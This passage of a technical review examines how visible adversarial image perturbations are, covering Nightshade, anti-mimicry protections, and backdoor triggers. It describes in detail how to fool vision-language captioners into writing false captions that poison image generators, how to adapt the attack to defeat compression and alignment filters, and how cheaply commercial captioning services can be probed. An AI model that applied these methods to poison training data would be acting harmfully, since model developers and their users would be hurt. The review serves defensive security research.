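Shan and colleagues write that the poisoned images "look visually identical to their benign counterparts". Their evidence is a figure with four original images and their poisoned versions. The paper also includes a study in which 185 people each saw 20 images generated by the models and judged how accurately the prompt described each one. This measures whether the poison works, but not whether anyone would notice it in the training images.

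Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a test at any budget other than 0.07. Shan's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today’s AI Ecosystem*, describes the Nightshade work with the same budget. Its list of figures includes tests of several budgets for Glaze and Fawkes (an earlier tool that alters photographs of faces to defeat face recognition), but none for Nightshade.

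The Glaze results cannot fill this gap, because Glaze had little left to gain above a budget of 0.05. Nightshade with 50 images succeeds only 70–80% of the time, so a larger budget might reduce the number of images needed. It is equally possible that a budget of 0.03 would work almost as well as 0.07.

*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) used the official code for its Nightshade experiments but replaced the LPIPS limit with a pixel bound. It reports that this made the changes to the images more noticeable but the results more stable. The LPIPS limit may weaken the poison, or it may only make the optimization harder. The paper reports no comparison that would distinguish these explanations.

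### Making a program write the false caption

Dirty-label poison is also weakened because many trainers no longer use the captions they find on the web. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, surveyed 13 image generators. Since DALL-E 3 in 2023, every model in the survey with documented training data has used captions written by a vision-language model, a program that can describe images in text. If someone posts a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog, this program writes a new caption about a cat.

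Nightshade withstands recaptioning because its captions were already accurate. When Shan and colleagues used the captioning program BLIP to rewrite every caption, the new captions usually still named the poisoned concept or a related one, and the attack's success fell by less than 6%.

Wu and colleagues attack the captioning program instead. To make an image generator draw statues when someone asks for a cat, they take a picture of a statue, r, and a picture of a cat, t, and search for a perturbation δ that solves

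minimise distance(φ(r + δ), φ(t)), subject to no pixel value changing by more than ε.

Here φ is the captioning program's feature extractor. It gives the picture of a statue features close to those of a cat, so the program writes a caption about a cat. The trainer's own software thus produces dirty-label poison, a picture of a statue with a caption about a cat.

Both attacks match features, but the image generator learns different things from them. Nightshade's perturbation has to mislead the generator itself, whereas the attack by Wu and colleagues has to mislead only the captioning program, and the generator should still learn the statue's actual appearance. A single set of images can therefore poison any generator whose makers use that captioning program.

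### How success changes with the pixel bound

Wu and colleagues limit the perturbation with a pixel bound, normally 16/255, instead of LPIPS. They also tested bounds of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 32/255 on the captioning model CogVLM, using eight images for each of 25 concept pairs. An attack counted as successful if the caption named the false concept, left out the real one and, by CLIP score, matched a picture of the false concept (such as a cat) better than a picture of the real one (such as a statue).

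Success rose with the bound, reaching 91% at 16/255, but improved little at 32/255. The captions also became more precise. At 2/255, they fitted the target picture about 60% as well as its own caption did, compared with 96% at 16/255. A more visible change therefore strengthens this attack, but the gains level off much as they do for Glaze.

Wu and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible but report no test with viewers, and earlier evidence makes the claim doubtful at 16/255. Viewers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed more than a third of perturbations at half that bound, and the *RAID* images at 16/255 have an average LPIPS more than three times Nightshade's budget. The comparison is rough, partly because Wu and colleagues' images are larger (1,024 pixels on each side), but an artist who compared the original and perturbed versions might well see the difference.

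Wu and colleagues tested an automatic filter that uses a version of CLIP to score how good a picture looks. When set to discard 5% of clean images, it removed only 6% of the poisoned ones, and it remained ineffective at 32/255. A trainer who relies on this kind of filter may let through noise that a person would notice.

The attack also worked better on detailed images. It fooled three captioning programs on 89–93% of images from a collection of detailed photographs, but on only 71–73% of images from LAION-Aesthetics, many of which show a single object on a plain or white background. Wu and colleagues suggest that plain images leave less room to hide a useful perturbation. But a pixel bound allows the same size of change on a blank wall as in foliage, so visibility alone cannot explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that pure white pixels can only get darker, which rules out half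 of the possible changes.

### From false captions to a poisoned model

To see whether the false captions would poison an image generator, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on image-caption pairs that included successfully mislabelled ones. For the detailed photographs and CogVLM's captions, the results were:

| Mislabelled images per concept | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
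| Poisoning success | 9% | 58% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

These numbers resemble Nightshade's, but the conditions favoured the poisoner more. With 125 poison images for each of 25 concepts, a quarter of the 12,500 training pairs were poisoned. In a stricter test, a model was trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, and the 500 mislabelled images per concept made up 2.5% of them. The poisoning success rate was 97%.

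Hiding the poison did not weaken it here. Wu and colleagues compared the perturbed images with ordinary dirty-label poison, which pairs the same pictures, unperturbed, with false captions added by hand. In six tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the perturbed images did better by 1 to 10 percentage points. On two larger models, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX, the two kinds of poison were within a point of each other. Wu and colleagues suspect that the perturbation raises the training loss, so the model changes more at each step. The perturbation also leaves the statue recognizable to the image generator, so it removes nothing the generator needs to learn from.

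### Commercial captioning services

The attack so far assumes that the poisoner can inspect the captioning program. It succeeded less than 1% of the time against a program it was not designed for. Wu and colleagues then optimised each perturbation against eight publicly available image encoders at once, with the same pixel bound of 16/255. This version fooled the captioning programs LLaVA on 73% of images and BLIP-3 on 81%, but CogVLM on only 19%. As with Nightshade, a better choice of what to optimise made the attack much more effective without raising the limit on pixel changes.

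They also tried it on commercial services from Microsoft and Google:

| Service | Images given a false caption | Poisoning success with images known to have false captions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 42% | 82% |
| Google Vertex | 45% | 73% |

The paper's summary reports a success rate of over 73% against commercial models, but that figure is for image generators trained only on poisoned images that the commercial models had already captioned falsely. Those models gave false captions to fewer than half of the images. The tests used the four pairs of concepts on which the original attack had worked best, so the attack would probably do worse on an average pair.

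A poisoner can still use these results, because anyone can pay a service to caption images and keep the ones that fool it. Microsoft charged $0.60 and Google $1.50 per 1,000 captions. At five queries per image, finding 125 images that fool the service would cost about $1 with Microsoft and $2 with Google. Getting those images into a training set captioned by the same service is harder. Wu and colleagues informed both companies, and Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact.

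### Defences and how the attack adapts

A trainer can slightly alter each image before captioning it, to try to disrupt the perturbation, and then train on the original image with the new caption. Wu and colleagues tested three such alterations, then adapted the attack by adding two terms to its objective. One makes the perturbation survive an approximation of JPEG compression, and the other raises CLIP's score for the match between the image and the false caption.

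| Alteration before captioning | False captions, original → adapted attack | Poisoning success, original → adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% → 89% | 4% → 94% |
| Blur | 11% → 42% | 9% → 76% |
| Random noise | 26% → 63% | 58% → 86% |

An alignment filter followed the same pattern. When set to discard 5% of clean pairs, it removed all of the original poison, as expected when captions don't match their images, but only 6% of the adapted poison. A person would still see a statue with a caption about a cat, so an alignment filter can miss a mismatch that is obvious to people if the poisoner has optimised against a similar model.

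The adapted attack keeps the same pixel bound, so a bound of 16/255 does not indicate how easily a program will detect the poison. It may not indicate how visible the poison is either. Wu and colleagues do not report whether the adapted images look noisier than the originals.

Redrawing every image with DiffPure, which Hönig and colleagues used against Glaze, reduced false captions to 1.7% even for the adapted attack. It also damaged the clean images and made the captions so much worse that a trainer applying a common quality threshold would discard more than a quarter of the dataset. Processing 50,000 images took over 26 days on one graphics card.

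When the trainer used three captioning programs and always kept the caption that CLIP scored highest, the adapted attack produced a false caption 99% of the time, because the attack had been optimised to score well with CLIP. When the trainer chose among the captions more randomly, false captions fell to 38%, but the poison still succeeded 60% of the time.

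## Photo and artwork protections compared at several noise levels

The Nightshade paper tests only one LPIPS budget, and Wu and colleagues varied the noise for only one attack. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025) offers a broader comparison. It measures both LPIPS and protection at four pixel bounds for eight methods that protect faces or artworks from copying, as Glaze does for artistic style.

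### The eight methods

Stable Diffusion and similar generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture's features, and the model learns to predict that noise using the caption as a guide. To draw a picture, the model starts from noise and removes it in steps. DreamBooth, a common fine-tuning method, links a few pictures of a face or style to a rare word that can then be used in prompts.

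The benchmark covers these protections:

- AdvDM increases the model's error in predicting the noise, which makes the picture hard to learn from.
- FSGM does the same using a stand-in model that has already learned the subject from clean pictures.
- ASPL alternates between training a stand-in model and updating the perturbation. ASPL and FSGM are two versions of a tool called Anti-DreamBooth.
- SimAC selects which denoising steps to attack and takes account of coarse and fine detail in the image.
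- MetaCloak computes the perturbation against several stand-in models and many image transformations, so that an edit to the picture is less likely to disable it.
- PhotoGuard moves the picture's features towards those of an unrelated image, much as Glaze moves them towards another style.
- Mist combines the objectives of AdvDM and PhotoGuard.
- SDS uses a cheaper approximation of the model's error to save computing time.

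### Results for faces

Ye and colleagues used photographs of 50 people and works by 50 artists. For each person or artist, they perturbed four pictures, fine-tuned a generator on them with DreamBooth and compared its output with four clean pictures. Their measures of protection include the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features a neural network extracts from two sets of images. A higher FID means the imitations resemble the real photographs less. Without protection, the FID for faces was 199.9.

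| Method | LPIPS at 4/255 | LPIPS at 16/255 | LPIPS, average | FID at 4/255 | FID at 8/255 | FID at 12/255 | FID at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.080 | 0.430 | 0.274 | 269.8 | 330.4 | 373.3 | 403.4 |
| ASPL | 0.121 | 0.463 | 0.311 | 289.0 | 339.1 | 380.8 | 416.7 |
| FSGM | 0.120 | 0.412 | 0.289 | 279.6 | 312.7 | 360.8 | 362.4 |
| MetaCloak | 0.064 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 274.5 | 372.6 | 429.4 | 448.9 |
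| Mist | 0.067 | 0.430 | 0.264 | 284.9 | 376.2 | 416.7 | 438.8 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.068 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 265.9 | 354.7 | 407.3 | 422.4 |
| SDS | 0.071 | 0.447 | 0.275 | 277.2 | 367.4 | 411.6 | 442.5 |
| SimAC | 0.089 | 0.389 | 0.255 | 323.9 | 356.5 | 376.9 | 392.9 |

The paper gives no separate LPIPS scores for 8/255 and 12/255, and does not name the network used to compute its scores. In its detailed results, the row labelled as the clean average gives an FID of 283.1, but this is actually the mean of the eight methods at 4/255. Anyone who took it for the unprotected baseline would conclude that five of the methods made imitation easier at that level, when all eight made it harder.

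### Protection at the same LPIPS

At a noise level of 16/255, AdvDM and Mist have the same LPIPS (0.430), but Mist has a higher FID (439 compared with 403). Averaged over all noise levels, AdvDM and MetaCloak have the same LPIPS (0.274), but MetaCloak has a higher FID (381 compared with 344).

By this measure, SimAC, Mist and MetaCloak offer the best combinations of LPIPS and FID. At both 4/255 and 16/255, for each of the other five methods, at least one of these three has a higher FID and an equal or lower LPIPS. The choice among the three depends on how high an LPIPS the owner will accept. At 16/255, for instance, moving from SimAC to MetaCloak raises LPIPS from 0.389 to 0.444 and FID from 393 to 449.

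Other measures can reverse the order. Ye and colleagues also report CLIP-IQAC, which uses CLIP to score how well an imitation fits its prompt, and LIQE, an automatic quality rating from 1 (bad) to 5 (perfect). Lower scores on either mean stronger protection. At the shared LPIPS of 0.430, AdvDM beats Mist on both, with a CLIP-IQAC of −0.47 to Mist's −0.26 and a LIQE of 1.0 to Mist's 1.5. Imitations of Mist-protected photographs look cleaner but are further from the real photographs, so the better choice depends on whether a person is more worried about a good likeness or a convincing picture.

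SimAC's advantage at 4/255 is more consistent. It has the best FID and CLIP-IQAC, and its LIQE is close to the lowest, but its LPIPS is higher than that of five of the other methods. The paper's text describes SimAC as having the lowest LPIPS throughout and being particularly stealthy at low noise levels, but the paper's table contradicts this.

The paper reports LPIPS only for faces, so its artwork results can't be used to compare visibility with efficacy. Protection raised the average FID for art from 320.6 to between 379 and 414, depending on the method. SDS did best by FID and SimAC by CLIP-IQAC.

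### Whether more noise ever gave less protection

By FID and CLIP-IQAC, every increase in the pixel bound gave every method more protection, though the gains shrank. MetaCloak's FID rose by 98 points between 4/255 and 8/255, by 57 in the next step and by 20 in the last. FSGM's rose by only 1.6 points between 12/255 and 16/255, so the extra noise added almost no protection.

When the noise rose from 12/255 to 16/255, the imitations' LIQE scores improved slightly for Mist (both round to 1.50), PhotoGuard (1.77 to 1.81) and SDS (1.58 to 1.60). These differences are too small to show that the extra noise helped the copier, especially as FID and CLIP-IQAC worsened.

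BRISQUE, an older automatic measure of image quality, shows a larger reversal. A higher score means a worse picture, yet SimAC's score falls from 13.7 to 11.4 as the noise increases. The measure is probably at fault. Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models*, observe that BRISQUE tends to fluctuate with protection strength because it was designed for blur, compression and ordinary noise. They consider FID closer to human preferences here, though potentially inconsistent when there are few images.

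Averages can also hide failures for individual owners. Ye and colleagues found that results varied widely from person to person. When Ahn and colleagues applied PhotoGuard to 20 artworks, protection varied just as much, and for some works the protected and unprotected versions gave the same result.

### Why one pixel bound is not enough

Researchers often compare protections at a single pixel bound, but methods that share a bound can differ greatly in LPIPS. At 4/255, ASPL's LPIPS is almost twice MetaCloak's. ASPL uses more of the permitted change, and its PSNR is 3 dB lower, which corresponds to about twice the squared error.

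The methods' ranking also changes with the noise bound. Between 4/255 and 16/255, MetaCloak goes from the lowest LPIPS to the third-highest, while FSGM goes from second-highest to second-lowest. Over the same range, SimAC falls from first to seventh in protection, measured by FID, and MetaCloak rises from sixth to first. The best method in a benchmark run at a single bound would therefore depend on the bound used. SimAC even protects better at 4/255 than FSGM does at 8/255.

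*Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that comparing protections at the same noise strength can mislead. The paper introduces FastProtect and compares it with PhotoGuard and other methods, using DISTS to measure how much each one changes the picture. On faces, at the same noise strength, PhotoGuard appears to protect far better, with an FID of 371 compared with 309 for FastProtect. But it also changes the picture more, with a DISTS of 0.258 compared with 0.149. When the researchers weakened PhotoGuard until its FID was also 309, its DISTS was still 0.189, so FastProtect distorts the pictures less for the same protection, at least by these two measures.

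### How much noise suits a face photo

Mi, Tang and colleagues (2024) write in *Visual-Friendly Concept Protection via Selective Adversarial Perturbations* that papers on protection tools usually set pixel bounds of 11/255 or 17/255, which they say owners of face photos generally find unacceptable. They cite no survey of owners, and they list Glaze among the tools with a bound of 11/255, although Glaze limits LPIPS instead.

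The complaint is still plausible. Viewers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study already noticed many perturbations at 8/255. In the eight-method benchmark, LPIPS at 16/255 was between 0.39 and 0.46, well above the budget of 0.2 that most artists in Glaze's survey rejected. The LPIPS scores may have been computed with different networks, but the gap is wide. Smooth skin probably makes the perturbations easier to see, as flat colour does for Glaze.

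### Concentrating the protection on the face

Mi and colleagues propose a method called VCPro, which starts from the idea that the owner of a portrait wants to protect the face and not the wall behind it. The owner marks the face with a mask m, which is 1 on the face and 0 elsewhere. If Δ is the model's error in predicting the noise at each position, the program tries to increase

L = ‖Δ ⊙ m‖² − ‖Δ ⊙ (1 − m)‖².

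This raises the error on the face and lowers it in the background. VCPro concentrates the protection on the face, though the perturbation can still change any pixel in the picture.

VCPro also penalises the changes that Mi and colleagues expect people to notice most. It splits the picture into coarse and fine detail and measures D, the squared difference between the coarse parts of the original and altered versions. Apart from a constant, the program minimises

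c × D − L,

where c sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty pushes the noise into fine detail and favours a fainter perturbation over the strongest one that the pixel bound allows.

Mi and colleagues built VCPro on Anti-DreamBooth and tested each change separately. They report no LPIPS scores. For visibility they use PSNR and the FID between protected and original photographs, for which a lower value now means a fainter change. CLIP-FACE is a CLIP-based quality score for the face. At 8/255, the results for one set of faces were:

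| Version | PSNR | FID from originals | Imitation's quality (LIQE) | Imitation's face quality (CLIP-FACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 3.95 | 0.38 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 32.4 | 96.2 | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| With the face mask only | 32.9 | 68.2 | 1.53 | 0.18 |
| With the coarse-detail penalty only | 35.0 | 30.1 | 2.16 | 0.30 |
| VCPro (both) | 35.3 | 27.0 | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| VCPro with noise only inside the mask | 36.6 | 18.6 | 2.68 | 0.31 |

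Most of the reduction in visibility comes from the penalty. The mask mainly keeps the protection on the face, where VCPro does slightly better than Anti-DreamBooth. VCPro protects the picture as a whole less well, since an imitation's average quality rises from "bad" to "poor" on the LIQE scale. Confining the noise to the face made the noise even fainter, but the imitation's face regained more than half of the quality it had lost. Strict confinement therefore weakens protection even for a subject that fills only part of the picture.

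Raising VCPro's pixel bound from 8/255 to 16/255 increased the FID between the protected and original images from 27 to 49, but lowered the imitation's LIQE only from 2.06 to 1.81. Mi and colleagues also tested Textual Inversion, which copies a face by learning a new word without changing the model's other weights. With this method, CLIP-FACE was −0.02 at 4/255, 0.03 at 8/255 and −0.02 at 16/255. Protection was nominally weaker at 8/255, but individual scores varied by far more than the 0.05 difference between settings.

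### What viewers preferred

Fifty people compared VCPro's pictures with other protected versions of the same photographs, all at 8/255, and chose the better-looking one or declared a tie. VCPro won between 68% and 96% of the votes, depending on the rival method. Mi and colleagues also compared VCPro with the unprotected originals:

| Photographs | Original preferred | Tie | VCPro preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
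| VGGFace2 | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| CelebA-HQ | 77% | 19% | 4% |

Some votes for the originals may have been guesses, but people who saw no difference should have guessed VCPro about as often. People therefore probably saw a loss of quality in most comparisons, even though VCPro was designed to avoid it. The result is worse for CelebA-HQ, even though VCPro's higher PSNR there (39.3 compared with 35.3) means a smaller average error, perhaps because noise stands out more on cleaner photographs.

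Viewers also recognised as synthetic 97.4% of the DreamBooth imitations made from VCPro-protected photographs on VGGFace2, and 95.7% on CelebA-HQ. Mi and colleagues give no figure for imitations made from unprotected photographs, so VCPro's contribution to these rates is unknown. People may recognise many DreamBooth portraits as synthetic even without VCPro.

### Moving noise to where people notice it least

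Limiting noise to a masked area works better for protecting a face than an artistic style, because a copier can learn style from any part of a picture. When Ahn and colleagues perturbed only the central or facial area of paintings, protection was weaker, with an FID of 260.2 compared with 299.1 when they perturbed the whole picture. They therefore keep some noise everywhere but vary its strength.

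Impasto is a method that can be added to existing protections. It estimates how visible a change would be at each position from five properties, including brightness, local contrast and texture complexity. It combines the five estimates using weights adjusted for each picture, then puts more noise where changes should be least visible. It also limits the noise by capping LPIPS and two other measures of the change. Impasto redraws the picture slightly with a diffusion model to estimate how much protection each area needs.

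Adding Impasto to PhotoGuard lowered the average DISTS of paintings from 0.181 to 0.158 at about the same protection (an FID of 278 without it and 281 with it). For cartoons, DISTS fell from 0.249 to 0.206. The placement of the noise seems to matter. In a test without the additional limits, Ahn and colleagues replaced the visibility map, which is based on human vision, with a random one. DISTS stayed at 0.17, but the FID fell from 287 to 278, meaning less protection.

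In a test of Impasto with PhotoGuard and AdvDM, sixty people saw the original image and chose the better-looking of two protected versions, one with Impasto and one without. Ahn and colleagues report that the votes support their method. Both versions may have looked altered, as in the 2AFC test, so the votes do not show that the noise is invisible.

FastProtect uses LPIPS to set the strength of the noise in each part of the picture. It first applies a ready-made perturbation at full strength, then computes the LPIPS difference at each position, because an average over the whole picture can hide a conspicuous patch. It then weakens the noise where the difference is large, down to about 43% of full strength in the most noticeable tenth of the picture, and strengthens it slightly where the difference is small.

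The researchers adjusted each method's strength to give similar protection and then compared the changes to the pictures:

| Pictures | FastProtect: DISTS / FID | PhotoGuard: DISTS / FID | Mist: DISTS / FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.155 / 223.0 | 0.203 / 223.0 | 0.185 / 217.2 |
| Faces | 0.149 / 308.9 | 0.189 / 308.7 | 0.154 / 307.5 |
| Paintings | 0.110 / 356.1 | 0.107 / 350.9 | 0.129 / 357.0 |
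| Cartoons | 0.186 / 220.3 | 0.209 / 219.1 | 0.223 / 223.7 |

FastProtect has a clear advantage for objects and cartoons, which often have flat areas, but none over PhotoGuard for paintings. It also has a lower LPIPS score for objects, at 0.258 compared with 0.347 for PhotoGuard. That comparison may favor FastProtect, because FastProtect uses the AlexNet version of LPIPS to place its noise and *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* scores the result with the VGG version. DISTS is a more independent check, but the paper reports no test with viewers and acknowledges that some distortion remains visible.

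Varying the noise by region can also make it harder to remove. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) blurs the noise by a different amount in each region, so that it is harder to recognise as noise without the original image. They report better protection against removal methods and smaller changes to the image on perceptual metrics. The noise is meant to protect pictures against editing rather than to poison a model.

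### Protected pictures that are easier to edit

A diffusion model can edit a photograph without fine-tuning by redrawing it to fit a user's prompt. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) found that edits of protected photographs often followed the prompt better than edits of the originals.

They edited photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5, with and without PhotoGuard, using prompts close to or far from the original caption. For a photograph of a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin, a close prompt asked for a boy in a blue shirt and a brick house, and a far prompt asked for two cats on a couch. They also asked for changes of artistic style. Two automatic measures, CLIP-S and PAC-S++, scored how well each result fitted its prompt. The table shows how often the protected version scored at least as well as the original:

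| Protection and task | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, close prompt | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| PhotoGuard, far prompt | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| PhotoGuard, new style for a photograph | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Mist, new style for an artwork | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Glaze, new style for an artwork | 54.1% | 56.9% |

If protection had no effect, the figures would be about 50%. The effect is therefore slight for Mist and Glaze and strongest when pictures protected by PhotoGuard are restyled. The effect is also most damaging for PhotoGuard, because it was designed to prevent editing.

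Tang and colleagues attribute the effect to the way diffusion models edit. The program adds noise to the picture's features, and the model removes noise, guided by the prompt. Noisier areas tend to get new content, while cleaner areas stay mostly unchanged. A protective perturbation makes the features noisier at each step, which lets the model change more of the picture to match the prompt.

To test this explanation, they replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with random noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels out of 255. Edits again matched their prompts better on average, for both close and far prompts. The effect therefore does not require a perturbation designed to mislead the model. Noise of this size gives a PSNR of about 34 dB, similar to several of the protections that Mi and colleagues tested at 8/255.

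If the explanation is right, stronger noise should make edits follow the prompt more closely, at least until the noise ruins the result. Tang and colleagues tested random noise at only one strength and reported no results for the protections across a range of strengths, so it is still unknown whether the effect grows with the noise.

An edit that fits the prompt better is not always worse for the owner. If someone asks for two cats on a couch, the best-fitting edit may keep almost nothing of the girl in the photograph. Tang and colleagues count an edit as successful if it fits the prompt and keeps some of the original content, but their scores measure only the fit. The finding is most worrying for close prompts and style changes, where the person editing the picture wants to keep most of it.

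## Backdoor triggers: when a visible mark gets a low LPIPS score

LPIPS averages over all positions in an image. This average describes the protections in Ye and colleagues' benchmark fairly well, because they can put noise anywhere in the picture. A backdoor attack can instead confine its change to one corner, and such a small mark can get a very low score even when anyone can see it.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

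A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. To plant the backdoor, an attacker typically adds the trigger to some of the training images, such as one in ten, and changes their labels to a class the attacker chooses. The model learns to associate the trigger with this class, whatever else the image shows. Once the model is in use, the attacker can add the trigger to any image to get the chosen label.

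Three kinds of trigger are common:

- A **patch** is a small block of pixels, such as a white square, that the attacker pastes over part of the image.
- A **blend** mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image.
- A **warp** bends the image slightly by shifting its pixels along a smooth pattern.

People may see a trigger when they screen the training data or when the attacker uses the finished model. If the attacker has also changed the labels, hiding the trigger does little to get the images past human screeners. In Zeng and colleagues' study, screeners caught most of the mislabelled images. LPIPS compares only the images, so its score can't reflect the risk that a wrong label will give them away.

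### The lowest score of seven triggers

*I2I Backdoor* tests triggers on networks that turn one image into another, such as those that remove noise or enlarge small pictures. The backdoored network works normally on ordinary images but outputs a picture of a bug when the trigger is present. The attacker trains the network and offers it for download, so the victim never sees the training images. The trigger's visibility therefore matters mainly when somebody uses the network.

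The paper measures stealth by the LPIPS distance between images with and without the trigger. The scores on four sets of images were:

| Trigger | LPIPS, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation of 20 levels out of 255 | 0.051–0.079 |
| Computed perturbation, at most 15 levels | 0.028–0.041 |
| Photo filter | 0.020–0.046 |
| Faint reflection of the bug picture | 0.013–0.043 |
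| Blend with 10% of the bug picture | 0.011–0.033 |
| Colour shift | 0.009–0.026 |
| Patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner | 0.004–0.007 |

The patch had the lowest LPIPS score on all four sets. *I2I Backdoor* calls it the most stealthy trigger by LPIPS, but suggests that the metric may be less sensitive to local, meaningless changes. It concludes that all seven triggers are highly stealthy because every score is below 0.08, but it did not test this with viewers.

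That conclusion is doubtful even for the Gaussian noise, which has sixteen times the squared error of the random noise that Tang and colleagues added to photographs. Most people would probably see the Gaussian noise on a clean photograph. Users of a noise-removing network expect noisy pictures, so they might not find it suspicious, but a square in the corner would be harder to explain.

The patch was also a poor trigger in several tests. It made the output for ordinary images worse on every noise-removing network. For a network called DPIR, the SSIM between the cleaned image and the noise-free original was 0.894 without a backdoor. Under one training method, it fell to 0.744 with the patch but was 0.896 with the computed perturbation. On one network for enlarging pictures, the patch often failed to produce the bug, and the output's SSIM with the bug picture was only 0.29, compared with 0.995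 for the computed perturbation. Each kind of trigger was tested at only one strength, so these results don't show what a larger patch or fainter noise would have achieved.

### How averaging hides a patch

Suppose that a trigger changes a share q of the positions in an image, that the average LPIPS distance at those positions is D, and that the features match everywhere else. The score is then

LPIPS = q × D.

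The table applies this to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels with a local distance of 1:

| Image size in pixels | Share covered by the patch | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 6.25% | 0.0625 |
| 128 × 128 | 1.56% | 0.0156 |
| 256 × 256 | 0.39% | 0.0039 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.10% | 0.0010 |

The patch is equally different from what it covers in all four rows. Only the amount of unchanged picture around it grows.

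*I2I Backdoor* describes a patch that covers one sixty-fourth of a 128 by 128 pixel image. If the whole score came from that area, the average local distance there would be 64 times the reported average, or between 0.26 and 0.45. Gaussian noise covers the whole image, so its average local distance equals its score of 0.05 to 0.08. By this estimate, the patch distorts the area it covers roughly four to eight times as much as the noise does, which reverses the ranking.

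The estimate is probably too high, because the patch also changes the features around it. Each position in a deep layer depends on a large area of the image, so some of the score comes from outside the patch.

This account fails on very small images. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) tests, among other triggers, a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels. The patch scored 0.018 on photographs 32 pixels wide and 0.107 on photographs 64 pixels wide. It covers only a quarter as much of the larger images, so averaging alone would have lowered the score to about 0.005.

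LPIPS averages over the positions in each layer, and small images leave few positions, which may partly explain why the patch is not diluted much. If an image 32 pixels wide enters AlexNet at its original size, the last three of the five layers that LPIPS uses have only one position each, compared with nine each at 64 pixels. The small number of positions does not explain why the patch's score rises sixfold. The two collections also contain different photographs, and the score of a warp trigger rose as well, from 0.007 to 0.026.

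SSIM also averages over positions. The same patch scored about 0.94 on both collections, so adding SSIM to a paper's results does not solve the problem.

### What to report beside the average

Authors could easily report the largest local distance as well, because LPIPS is an average of such distances. The layers' distance maps differ in size, so the program would first have to enlarge each one to the size of the image and add them together. A single odd position can determine the maximum, so the average over the most changed 1% of the image would be steadier.

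For the ImageNet photographs in *I2I Backdoor*, the simple estimate gives these figures:

| Trigger | Average over the image | Average over the most changed 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.004 | about 0.26 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.071 | 0.071 or somewhat more |

The second column would reveal the patch, but the first is still necessary because a faint tint over the whole image can be noticeable without producing a large distance at any one position. Papers should also report how much of the image the trigger covers, so that readers can judge how much averaging has diluted its effect on the score. None of these figures can show whether people notice the trigger unless someone calibrates them against viewers' judgments.

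### Spreading a trigger and weakening it

The opposite design spreads the trigger over the whole image. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain against Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) converts an image into a sum of waves of different frequencies, adds a fixed pattern to the strengths of those waves, and converts the result back into an image. A factor α multiplies the pattern to control the trigger's strength.

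On handwritten digits, they tested three strengths:

| α | Euclidean size of the change | Attack success | Passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 98.48% | 48 |
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 99.99% | 10 |
| 1 | 0.122 | 99.99% | 3 |

A trigger one-tenth as strong worked almost as well, but the model needed sixteen times as many passes through the data to learn it. The attacker here trains the model for a client, so they can run the extra passes. Someone who only adds poisoned images to a dataset can't control how long training lasts, so a fainter trigger may fail for them.

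For colour photographs, success generally rose with α. At the settings the researchers considered the best compromise, two versions of the trigger scored 0.0019 and 0.0008 on LPIPS, with success rates of about 90% and 89%. Both scores are below those of the patch in *I2I Backdoor*. A low average can thus come from a slight change across the whole image or a strong change in a small area, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

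### A visible patch that the model absorbs

A trigger may also affect how the model represents the poisoned images, which none of the image measures capture. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stealth score for this effect based on mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another, and it is zero when the two are independent.

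They estimate two kinds of mutual information during training:

- I(X; T), between the input image X and the features T in the model's last hidden layer, reflects how much the features retain about the image.
- I(T; Y), between those features and the predicted probabilities Y, serves as a rough measure of how certain the model is.

For each kind, they take the value for the attacker's target class and subtract the average for the other classes:

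Δ = |value for the target class − average for the other classes|

They do this at several stages of training and for three sets of images from the target class: the poisoned ones, the clean ones and both together. They then rescale the values to make them comparable and average all these differences to get the score. A low score means the target class develops much like the others.

On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned, the scores for four triggers were:

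| Trigger | Stealth score (lower is stealthier) | Image measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.282 | High LPIPS, low PSNR and SSIM |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.400 | In between |
| Blend | 0.444 | In between |
| Frequency pattern (FTrojan) | 0.550 | Low LPIPS, PSNR above 40 dB, SSIM of about 1 |

The patch and the frequency pattern rank in opposite order on the two kinds of stealth. Liu and colleagues explain that the model learns a patch quickly while still taking in the rest of the image, so its predictions for poisoned images are about as certain as for clean ones. A blend disturbs the whole image, and the model comes to rely on the trigger and discard most other content.

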